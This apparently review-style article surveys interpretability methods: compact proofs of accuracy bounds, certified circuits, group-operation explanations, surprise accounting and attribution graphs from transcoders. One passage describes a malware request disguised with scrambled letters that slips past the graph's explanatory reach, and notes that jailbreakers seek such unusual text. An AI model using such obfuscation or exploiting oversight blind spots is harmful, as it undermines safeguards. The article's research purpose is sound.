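| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2^47 |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2^25 |
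| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2^21 |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean-and-difference step | 0.349 | 2^21 |
| Sub-cubic, with the direct path approximated and a tailored limit on the error | 0.633 | 2^21 |
| Sub-cubic, with the direct path approximated and a generic limit on the error | 0.0000034 | 2^21 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. For a typical network, it certifies the answers to about 16 million sequences and leaves 787,000 undecided. The network is wrong on only about 13,400 of these, so it gets roughly 98% of them right even though the proof does not certify them.

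The sub-cubic results show how much a bound can depend on the proof writer's skill. Leaving out the mean-and-difference step halves the bound for the same networks and the same amount of compute. Someone who saw only the figure of 0.349 might mistakenly conclude that these networks are bad at the task or that the explanation is badly wrong.

The last row is a real case of a tiny remainder that can't be ignored in a proof. Although the direct path hardly matters next to copying, the generic limit on the error from approximating it is so loose that the proof certifies only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. A limit designed for this kind of calculation raises the bound to 0.633. Loose limits can also compound when a network has many steps to approximate, which is one reason to doubt that such proofs will scale.

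### Longer sequences

These savings have no practical use for four numbers, because brute force takes only about a minute or a minute and a half, as Jason Gross told Filan. The method is more valuable for longer sequences, where the compute needed for brute force grows exponentially. Twenty numbers from 0 to 63 can form about 10^36 sequences. Gross and colleagues estimate that running the model on all of them would take 2^148 operations, about 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

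They trained another 604 networks for longer sequences, including some with a larger vocabulary, and reused the same proof strategies. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave average bounds of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty. For the networks that read twenty numbers, the guarantee covers far more inputs than anyone could run.

A skeptic could reply that sampling gives a better figure for accuracy. The researchers used sampling to estimate that the twenty-number networks are about 99.5% accurate, and a few thousand random tests would support a lower limit close to 99%. The proof adds little for someone who cares only about average accuracy on random sequences.

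A proof adds much more for someone who doesn't know which inputs to expect. The program divides the inputs into cases and bounds the performance in each, so the researchers can reweight the cases to get a bound for any other distribution over the same sequences. An adversary who stays within the certified cases will never find a wrong answer. These cases also give a company a list of safe inputs, which clean test results don't provide, so it could put a filter in front of the network to reject all other inputs. The filter would reject about 12% of random sequences of twenty numbers, and the network would be certain to answer the rest correctly.

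However, the guarantee may be much weaker for some distributions. If users mostly enter sequences in which the two largest numbers are close together, most of their inputs may be cases that the proof could not certify. Jason Gross acknowledged to Filan that changing the weighting is easy but can produce much worse bounds.

### Rounding and hand-written mathematics

Strictly speaking, the proofs have a gap. Q is about real numbers with unlimited precision, while computers store a limited number of digits and round after each step. This rounding affects both the program C and the network.

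To close the gap, someone would have to prove that rounding changes the result of C by at most some small ε and the network's accuracy by at most some small ε′. The guarantee would then be b − ε − ε′. Gross and colleagues leave this to future work but expect that existing methods can handle it. The effect of rounding is almost certainly tiny for such a small network, but a proof should remove the need for that judgment.

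Q is also mathematics that people wrote and checked by hand. Jason Gross said they could have used a proof assistant, software that verifies every logical step. For a toy network, careful reading is probably enough. Skipping the machine check would be hard to justify if a decision about a dangerous system depended on the theorem.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

A proof can also be about an explanation of the network instead of the network's accuracy. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits that provably behave like the full network over a continuous region of inputs. They use α,β-CROWN, a leading neural-network verifier. Given a network, a region of inputs and a description of an unacceptable output, a verifier tries to determine whether any input in the region produces that output. It calculates upper and lower limits for each layer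 in turn and splits the problem into smaller cases if these limits are too loose to settle the question.

Verifiers normally examine one network at a time. To compare two, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. They then ask whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a tolerance δ. Their method can provide three kinds of guarantee:

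- **Input robustness:** the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's for every input in the region, with the rest of the network fixed at a constant such as zero.
- **Patching robustness:** on given inputs, the circuit stays within δ of the network even when the rest of the network takes any values that some input in the region could produce.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no unnecessary parts, in one of several senses.

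Patching robustness is similar to pessimal ablation but less pessimistic. It covers the worst combination of values the network can reach within a region, while a proof like those for Max-of-K may have to allow for values that never occur but that nobody has ruled out.

The basic search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one part at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier certifies that the smaller circuit still meets the guarantee, so every circuit it finds is robust by construction. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with an ordinary check on a few sample images, then used the verifier to test the resulting circuits.

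| Network | Circuits from the ordinary search that were robust | Time per circuit, ordinary search | Time per circuit, certified search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger, for example 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 for the digit network. But the networks are small. The digit network has 10,479 trainable parameters, and the largest of the others has 72 convolutional filters, which detect local patterns in an image. Each circuit is also guaranteed to match its network only near three images of the same class, where each input value changes by at most 0.01 for digits and 0.001 for traffic signs.

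Even so, many circuits that passed the ordinary check failed somewhere in these tiny regions. This is strong evidence that agreement on a few samples doesn't imply agreement on their immediate neighbors. The figures make the practical problem look worse than it is, though, because a circuit for the digit network counts as a failure if its score for the right digit is ever off by more than 2 points, even if its answer doesn't change. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the right digit to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the circuits from the ordinary search were robust.

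Larger regions produce larger circuits. When the researchers allowed changes of 0.05 instead of 0.01 for digits, the average certified circuit grew from about 16 neurons to 29, which is most of the network. For runway images, doubling the permitted change to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit. Certifying patching robustness on the photographs took about 90 minutes per circuit and kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters. The full network always matches itself, so a circuit that includes nearly all of it can be perfectly faithful without explaining much.

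Some queries also produced no answer. Verification of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and the researchers stopped most queries after 45 seconds. They allowed 120 seconds when they tested the patching robustness of the photograph circuits from the ordinary search, but 31% of the cases still timed out. The reported percentages exclude these cases.

### Two faithful circuits in one network

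A guarantee of faithfulness doesn't always identify the mechanism. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that takes two bits and outputs the second. It has six parts and combines their outputs by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

One part of the network outputs the second input bit, so it is a faithful circuit on its own. Another part outputs the first bit, and a third outputs the XOR of both bits. Together these two also produce the second bit, because the first bit cancels out. Both circuits match the full network on all four possible inputs, and removing any part of either circuit would break the match. A proof of perfect agreement can therefore support two different accounts of the same network.

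The first circuit is smaller, and Hadad and colleagues give a method for finding the smallest one. It looks for blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The size of the smallest selection that includes a part from each blocking set is therefore a lower limit on the size of a faithful circuit. With enough blocking sets, that selection is itself the smallest faithful circuit. This works only if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, which Hadad and colleagues prove under certain conditions on the regions. Size is a reasonable way to choose between two faithful circuits, but it doesn't show that the network relies on the smaller one.

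### Local and global guarantees

The circuits' guarantees are local, like most results in formal verification. Local guarantees suit threats where an attacker changes a known image too slightly for a person to notice. The bounds for Max-of-K are global, meaning they cover every valid input.

Covering every possible input with local guarantees is impractical. An image of a digit has 784 pixels. If each pixel has a value from 0 to 1, and each guarantee allows every pixel to change by up to 0.01 in either direction, it takes 50^784 guarantees, or about 10^1332, to cover all possible images. Nearly all of these images would be meaningless noise, but the guarantees can't be limited to the meaningful ones because nobody has a list of them.

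A global proof therefore has to use some regularity in how the network processes different inputs, as the cubic proof does when it derives the result for one sequence from the results for two simpler ones. Jason Gross expects such regularities wherever a network generalizes, because a network that generalizes doesn't handle every input as a special case. People had to study the weights to find these regularities and then design a proof around them. Verifiers work on any network of a supported type without anyone having to understand its weights, which is a large part of their appeal.

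Global guarantees also require a definition of the right answer for every input. This definition takes one line of mathematics when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. But no one has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a bird, and a global proof that a classifier recognizes birds cannot begin without one. Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from an image that a person has already labeled.

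## Proof length and compression as measures of understanding

Scores from intervention tests are hard to interpret. In the bracket study, the same hypothesis scored 72% or −113% depending on the baseline. Compact proofs are a proposed alternative for grading explanations. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove a bound on its performance with less work than running it on every input. The length of the proof measures how far they have compressed the network's behavior, and the tightness of the bound measures how much the compression lost.

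Neither proof length nor the tightness of the bound is enough by itself, since brute force gives a perfect bound without any understanding and a vacuous proof can be very short. A better explanation gives a tighter bound for the same length, or a shorter proof of the same bound. Gross and colleagues divide the bound by the network's true accuracy, so that the network's own mistakes don't count against the explanation. The bound from their cubic proof for the four-number networks is about 95% of the true accuracy. The same compute spent running the network would certify well under 0.01% of the sequences.

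### Unexplained dimensionality

Gross and colleagues also wanted to measure how much understanding a proof uses. Their measure, unexplained dimensionality, is the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behavior completely, assuming the network has the structure the proof relies on. For each part of the computation that the proof treats as a black box, they count the numbers needed to specify what that part does, then add up the counts.

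The brute-force proof treats the whole network as a black box, so specifying the network's behavior takes one number for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 64⁴ sequences, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof divides the network into attention, copying and the direct path, each of which needs a table of 64 × 64 numbers. The effects of position need two more small tables, for a total of 12,800 numbers, or about 2¹⁴.

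| Proof | Unexplained dimensions | Estimated operations | Bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^30 | 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2^14 | 2^25 | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^13 | 2^21 | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, with attention approximated by its main pattern | 2^12 | 2^22 | 0.675 |
| The same, with a cheaper limit on the error | 2^12 | 2^21 | 0.316 |

Shorter proofs generally leave fewer dimensions unexplained, a correlation Gross and colleagues call suggestive. In these five rows, the correlation comes almost entirely from the two large steps at the top. The three sub-cubic proofs differ by a factor of about two on both measures, in no consistent order. The contrast with brute force is much clearer for longer sequences. With twenty numbers instead of four, the brute-force figure rises to 2^126, while the cubic proof's stays at about 2^14.

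### Faithfulness and tightness

If the measure works, a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound at the same proof length. Some of the sub-cubic proofs replace the table of attention strengths with its strongest pattern, in which attention depends only on the size of a number. This simplification is more accurate in some of the 151 networks than in others. Gross and colleagues measured how accurate it was by dividing the strength of the strongest pattern by that of the second strongest.

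The proofs gave tighter bounds for networks with a higher ratio. In the clearest case, the share of accuracy recovered rose by about two percentage points for each increase of 100 in the ratio, which averages around 620. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation between networks (R² = 0.41). For longer sequences and a larger vocabulary, it accounted for between 22% and 42%. Faithfulness clearly affects how tight the bound is, but it can't be inferred with much confidence from the bound alone.

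Across all the proof strategies taken together, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. A proof that uses more understanding usually compresses the network further, which loses more detail unless the network fits the explanation exactly. Comparing bounds is therefore informative only for proofs of similar length.

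### Two accounts of the same networks

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to judge between rival explanations. Their main task uses the group S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

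Two earlier teams had studied networks with this design and reached different conclusions. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that each neuron tracks a coset, a set of related rearrangements such as all those that move the second object to the fourth place. The neuron then helps rule out the answers in that set when they are wrong.

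Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons but not how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the ReLU step works. The coset account fits many choices of weights, including some that would perform badly, and it omits the biases. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful accuracy bound from either account.

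Wu and colleagues' own account is geometric. Four objects can be pictured as the corners of a tetrahedron, so that every rearrangement of the objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way. For five objects, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Wu and colleagues found that the networks' weights encode sets of points like these, and that each neuron handles one pair of points.

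This structure makes all the inputs equivalent. Let x and y be the two rearrangements, z a possible answer, ⋆ the operation of combining rearrangements, and x⁻¹ the rearrangement that undoes x. In a network that follows the account exactly, the score of z depends only on

x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹

which leaves every object in place exactly when z is the right answer. If such a network is right on one input, it is right on all 14,400.

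Real networks only approximate this pattern, so the proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the right answer's lead over its nearest rival in the idealized network.
3. For each input, bound how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs on which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

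As in the Max-of-K proofs, a wrong explanation can't make the bound false.

### The networks that failed

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. The geometric account gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of them, and the check took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. This threefold speedup is small, but it should grow with the size of the group, because the number of steps increases with the square of that size instead of the cube. The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network, because the possible difference between the real and idealized networks was always larger than the lead.

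For most networks, the geometric account gave a bound of either nearly 100% or 0%. Many of the networks on which it failed did not fit the account. In some, a quantity that should have been the same for every pair of points varied. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the missing sum in some other way.

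They found one of these two deviations in 45% of the networks. The other 55% had an average bound of 91.7%. Since the average over all 100 was 50.4%, the networks with a deviation must have averaged almost zero. So in this study, a failed proof usually meant that the explanation was wrong for that network. The two earlier accounts would not have revealed this, because they describe properties that all the networks Wu and colleagues examined have.

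Intervention tests were less informative. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with interventions, but Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction when they repeated the same interventions on a network that the coset account cannot describe.

### Addition as numerical integration

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, looked for a compact explanation of a step that earlier work had left unexplained. Their networks add two numbers a and b, each from 0 to 58, and start again from 0 after 58, as hours do on a clock. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, and that the MLP turns waves cos(k(a + b)/2) into waves of twice the frequency, cos(k(a + b)), where k sets the frequency. Those researchers had confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every input, so by the standard of compact proofs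 they had not explained it at all.

Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral, the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

where c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, so the MLP gives that answer the highest score. Each of the 512 neurons has its own angle φ and contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve. The height is the value of the curve at that angle, and the width comes from the neuron's weights.

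The integral also gives a way to bound the error without running the network. The slope of the curve being integrated never exceeds 2, which limits the difference between the area of a rectangle of known width and the area under its piece of the curve. Adding these limits over all the neurons bounds the error for every a, b and c at once. The calculation goes through the neurons once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, rather than the number of parameters times the number of inputs.

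For the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the proved upper bounds on the relative error were between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency. Any bound below 100% is non-vacuous. The actual error was 3–5%. Most of the gap arises because rectangles overlap in some places and leave spaces in others, and these errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently, so they have to leave it out of the proof.

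They then trained 151 networks with different random seeds and calculated error bounds for the 100 in which every neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. These networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and for 82% of these the actual errors were all below 10%. In those cases, the median proved bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound. The tighter bound shows real compression, but it covers only the nonlinear part of one step, so it doesn't guarantee that the network adds correctly.

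The study also shows that a bound on one mechanism can miss something important. The integral implies that the scores should weaken for some pairs of inputs, but the network's actual scores barely weaken. Yip and colleagues traced this to a second, smaller wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency, which strengthens the right answer where the main wave is weak.

### Surprise accounting

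ARC supported the work on compact proofs, although it considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published in 2024, therefore proposes a measure that doesn't require a proof. It adds two quantities, both in bits:

total surprise = bits needed to state the explanation + bits of surprise that remain once it is accepted

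If an explanation assigns probability P to an observed fact, the remaining surprise is −log₂ P bits. A fact with probability one half leaves one bit of surprise, and a certain fact leaves none. The best explanation leaves the least total surprise across the observed facts.

ARC's worked example is a small logical circuit that outputs TRUE on all 256 of its possible inputs. With no explanation, each output is as uncertain as a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Listing all the outputs would not help, because the list would take 256 bits to state. An explanation that takes 30 bits to state and gives each output a 99% chance of being TRUE would leave about 4 bits of surprise, for a total of 34. ARC's own final explanation comes to 23 bits.

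A compact proof is judged on both length and tightness, and people must decide how to trade them off. Surprise accounting measures both in bits. It also lets an explanation treat noise as random, whereas a proof must allow for the worst case. But it relies on a somewhat arbitrary starting point. ARC counts one bit for the fact that a gate computes OR, because it compares the circuit with random circuits in which each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR. If it allowed more kinds of gate, the same fact would take more bits. ARC's researchers acknowledge this problem and had not solved it when they discussed the example.

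The bigger difficulty for safety is that surprise accounting evaluates explanations of known facts, while a safety argument concerns behavior that nobody has observed. In the discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC suggested first explaining the model's ordinary performance and then adjusting that explanation to focus on rare cases. ARC was already considering other objectives for this purpose and later turned to the matching sampling principle.

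In *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks released in January 2026, ARC treats an explanation of a model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss. ARC still uses surprise accounting to decide whether it fully understands a model, but for practical purposes it looks at the estimate's average squared error. Full understanding is a very demanding standard. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, according to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo*, a summary of the release.

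### What counts as length

A proof can be long in one formal language and short in another. Gross and colleagues use proof length as a measure of checking time, so they accept any proof system in which the two are proportional. Some systems allow a short proof that takes a long calculation to check, and for these they would count the checker's steps instead.

Proof length is different from description length. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides from a talk on the method, includes a brute-force program that is only a few lines long but counts as a very long proof because running it takes so many steps. A measure of understanding should count it as long, since trying everything doesn't explain anything.

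The choice of proof system and the quality of the code affect the figures. They could hardly explain the difference between 2^47 and 2^25 operations, but they could easily reverse the order of 2^21 and 2^22. The threefold speedup in the S5 study also depends on the particular programs measured. The change from cubic to quadratic growth is better evidence because it doesn't depend on code quality.

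### Short proofs that nobody understands

A checker can verify a proof that no person could follow. Gross and colleagues argue that compact proofs do provide understanding. For example, when they replaced the direct path's contribution for each last number with an average over all last numbers, the bound barely changed, which implies that the direct path hardly depends on the last number. But people had designed these proofs around what they already knew, and the researchers concede that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. A proof found by a machine might exploit a regularity that nobody can describe.

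Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Topos Institute lists automation as one reason to want such a metric, because a pipeline that produces explanations without human help needs a way to grade them without human judgment. A company that only needs a bound on a specified failure rate could use an unreadable proof. Someone who wants to know what the network might do beyond what the theorem covers needs an explanation that people can apply to new questions, and proof length doesn't measure whether they can.

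### True explanations without short proofs

The most serious objection is that a correct explanation may not lead to a useful short proof. In the Max-of-K networks, the table of attention strengths is the product of four matrices, each with one main pattern plus a small remainder that looks like noise. The researchers needed to bound how much these remainders could change the relative attention that different numbers receive.

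Topos Institute's slides compare several ways to calculate this limit. Multiplying everything out gives about 1.8, multiplying out only some of the matrices gives 5.7, and combining worst cases matrix by matrix gives 97. The last figure is more than 50 times too large because it allows for the errors in all four matrices reinforcing each other. They don't, but Gross and colleagues could not find a short argument that rules this out, and the resulting accuracy bound was trivial.

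They suspect that often no such argument exists. Random errors usually don't reinforce each other, and there is no particular reason why they don't, so there may be nothing for a person to discover. There may still be a convincing heuristic argument, and Hilton mentions the mathematician John Conway's word "probvious" for mathematical statements supported in this way.

Gross and colleagues nevertheless maintain that the difficulties with proofs are difficulties in understanding networks. This is plausible for the S5 networks whose proofs failed because the networks had a different structure. It is less plausible for the attention table, where the missing knowledge is only that some small numbers don't happen to add up to a large error. A researcher could replace those numbers with random ones of similar size and see that the network still works. That would be good evidence that the explanation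 is adequate, but it would prove nothing about the original network.

Wu and colleagues reasonably conclude from their results that a tight bound obtained much faster than brute force is strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against one. For example, the coset account scored zero even though it contains true observations. They also acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary.

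### Comparison with the explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate several interpretability methods, including compact proofs, using criteria from the philosophy of science that they call explanatory virtues. They apply these virtues only to valid explanations, which concern the model itself, refer to real parts of it, give a step-by-step causal account and make testable predictions. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues.

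Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs as promising because the method directly rewards both accuracy, measured by how tight the bound is, and simplicity, measured by how efficiently the proof can be checked. Jaburi also co-authored the S5 study, so this assessment is not independent. One gap in the proposal is that checking time differs from all three kinds of simplicity they distinguish: the number of things an explanation refers to, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They regard the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open question.

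Proof length also doesn't measure whether an explanation answers questions it was not designed to answer. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed that networks trained on S5 learn one type of matrix representation much more often than another, although both have four dimensions. The geometric account explains this by showing that the common type needs a set of only 5 points, and therefore at least 25 neurons to cover every pair, while the rare type needs 10 points and 100 neurons. This is some of the best evidence for the account, but it doesn't affect the length of the proof or the tightness of the bound.

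## What a replacement model shows about the original network

Researchers have mostly used compact proofs and heuristic estimates on networks small enough that they can work with the weights directly. For large language models, they often train a more interpretable model, called a replacement model, to imitate parts of the original, and then study the replacement. What they find there may not be true of the original, so a safety argument also needs evidence that the finding carries over.

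The best-known version comes from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. Researchers from several organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the work on Neuronpedia, a site that hosts such analyses.

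### Transcoders

Neurons often have several unrelated meanings, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by describing a layer's activations with a few features from a large dictionary. But the next MLP layer still computes with neurons, so it is unclear how the features before it produce the features after it.

A transcoder replaces an MLP layer. It receives the same input and learns to predict the layer's output with only a few active features at a time, so researchers can follow one feature's effect on another without going through thousands of neurons. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits, hoping to describe how a circuit behaves in general and not just on one input.

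Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the model's internal state at layer ℓ, the feature activations a(ℓ) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weight tables W and D to reduce the squared difference between ŷ and the true MLP output, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

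### Matching the original on one prompt

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary text, much of which is easier to predict. The mismatch arises partly because a small error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the errors compound.

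A local replacement model corrects the replacement model for a particular prompt in two ways. At every layer and token position, it adds a constant equal to the original MLP's output minus the transcoder's prediction. It also reuses the attention patterns and the normalization factors (which rescale activations) from the original network's run on that prompt.

The local replacement model has exactly the same outputs as the original because it includes corrections for the transcoder's errors. The match isn't evidence that the transcoder is good, since a badly trained one would match just as exactly, with larger corrections.

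### How researchers make an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the local replacement model gets from the prompt to one output token. Researchers make it as follows:

1. Run the original on the prompt and store its attention patterns, normalization factors, and MLP inputs and outputs.
2. Calculate which transcoder features are active, and how far the transcoder's prediction is from each MLP output.
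3. Create a node for each token in the prompt, each active feature and each likely output token. Create an error node at every layer and position to hold the difference between the original's activations and the replacement's.
4. Calculate the edge from each source s to each target t as A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t), the source's activation times the weight that connects the two. Because attention is frozen, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its value before the threshold.
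5. Prune the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. With the default settings, this removes about 90% of the nodes and gives up about 20% of the explained behavior.
6. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut.

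The researchers tested this on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital almost unchanged. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then output "Sacramento". This swap probably wouldn't have worked if the model had only memorized the sentence about Dallas.

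### What the error node leaves out

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, writes out the decomposition behind these graphs. On a prompt p, it amounts to

y(p) = a₁(p) d₁ + a₂(p) d₂ + … + ε(p)

where y is the original activation, each aᵢ is the activation of a feature, dᵢ is the direction that the feature contributes, and ε is the error. The equation is always true, because ε is defined as whatever is left over.

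The graph contains only the value of ε on this prompt. Suppose an MLP's output is a single number, 10, of which features contribute 8 and the error 2. If suppressing a feature in an earlier layer lowers the later features' contribution from 8 to 5, the local replacement model gives 5 + 2 = 7. The original network's MLP might also give 7, but it might give 4 or 9, because its input has changed and the error of 2 was measured on the old input. Finding the new error requires running the original network again.

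The same is true when the prompt changes. For a new prompt p′, the local replacement model would predict ŷ(p′) + ε(p), while the original's activation is ŷ(p′) + ε(p′). The attribution graph doesn't limit the difference between the two errors. It fixes ε at ε(p), the one value that makes the explanation exactly right for the original prompt p. A resampling test would at least replace ε with values from other prompts, and a proof would allow for its worst value.

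Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so researchers can't trace them back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a request for malware disguised with scrambled capitals and letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, and the graph doesn't show what led to the refusal. They suspect the transcoder does badly here because the prompt is unlike typical text. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since jailbreak writers often look for unusual text.

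Freezing attention causes a similar problem. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. Researchers had already used induction heads to explain this step in small models, so the newer method reveals less on this prompt than the older one did.

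### How much of the influence comes from errors

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of errors. They first take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes.

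The replacement score is usually lower than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If five nodes in a row each receive 10% of their input from an error node, completeness is 0.9, but only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence on the output comes from the prompt.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated both scores for four designs of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, an openly available language model. The table compares the designs' average scores with those of one Anthropic graph, for a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone".

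| Original model | Replacement | Prompts | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | Cross-layer transcoder | 1 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 18-layer model | A separate transcoder for each layer | 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Four cross-layer designs | 100 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.58–0.62 |

In both studies, about 40% of the influence on the output begins at error nodes when the replacement uses cross-layer transcoders. But replacement scores depend on more than how well the replacement imitates the original. One of the four designs for Qwen left the most variance unexplained (32%, compared with 27% for the best) but had the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gave the influence more paths through features.

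The errors also vary by layer. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer the same number of active features, the unexplained variance was 5–12% in the first few layers and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19 of Qwen's 36. Lindsey and colleagues usually found Haiku's more abstract features in the middle of their graphs. If Qwen is similar, the replacement is least accurate in the layers that matter most for questions about plans or goals. Doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by only about 11%. At that rate, halving it would take a dictionary about 76 times as large.

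Pruning lowers the scores further. For another acronym prompt, completeness is 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 for the default graph with 55 nodes. The diagrams in the case studies are simpler still. They omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a math problem, so Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behavior the diagrams account for. Some later work leaves out even the error nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies a model that handles images and text, defines graphs with nodes only for tokens, features and outputs, so a reader can't tell from such a graph how much the features miss.

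### Perturbing the original

The scores describe the graph, and they could be high even if the original network worked differently. To check the original, Ameisen and colleagues individually switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The influence in the graph and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that they ranked all pairs of features in the same order.

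Some of this agreement may be automatic. To perturb a cross-layer feature, the researchers fix the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer. With attention also frozen, direct effects up to that layer have to agree with the graph, as both papers acknowledge. The informative cases are indirect effects, in which one feature changes a second and the second changes a third, and effects on the model's actual output. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effects on output the most important evidence.

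A broader test compared the effects of making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). But the normalized squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstruct activations better.

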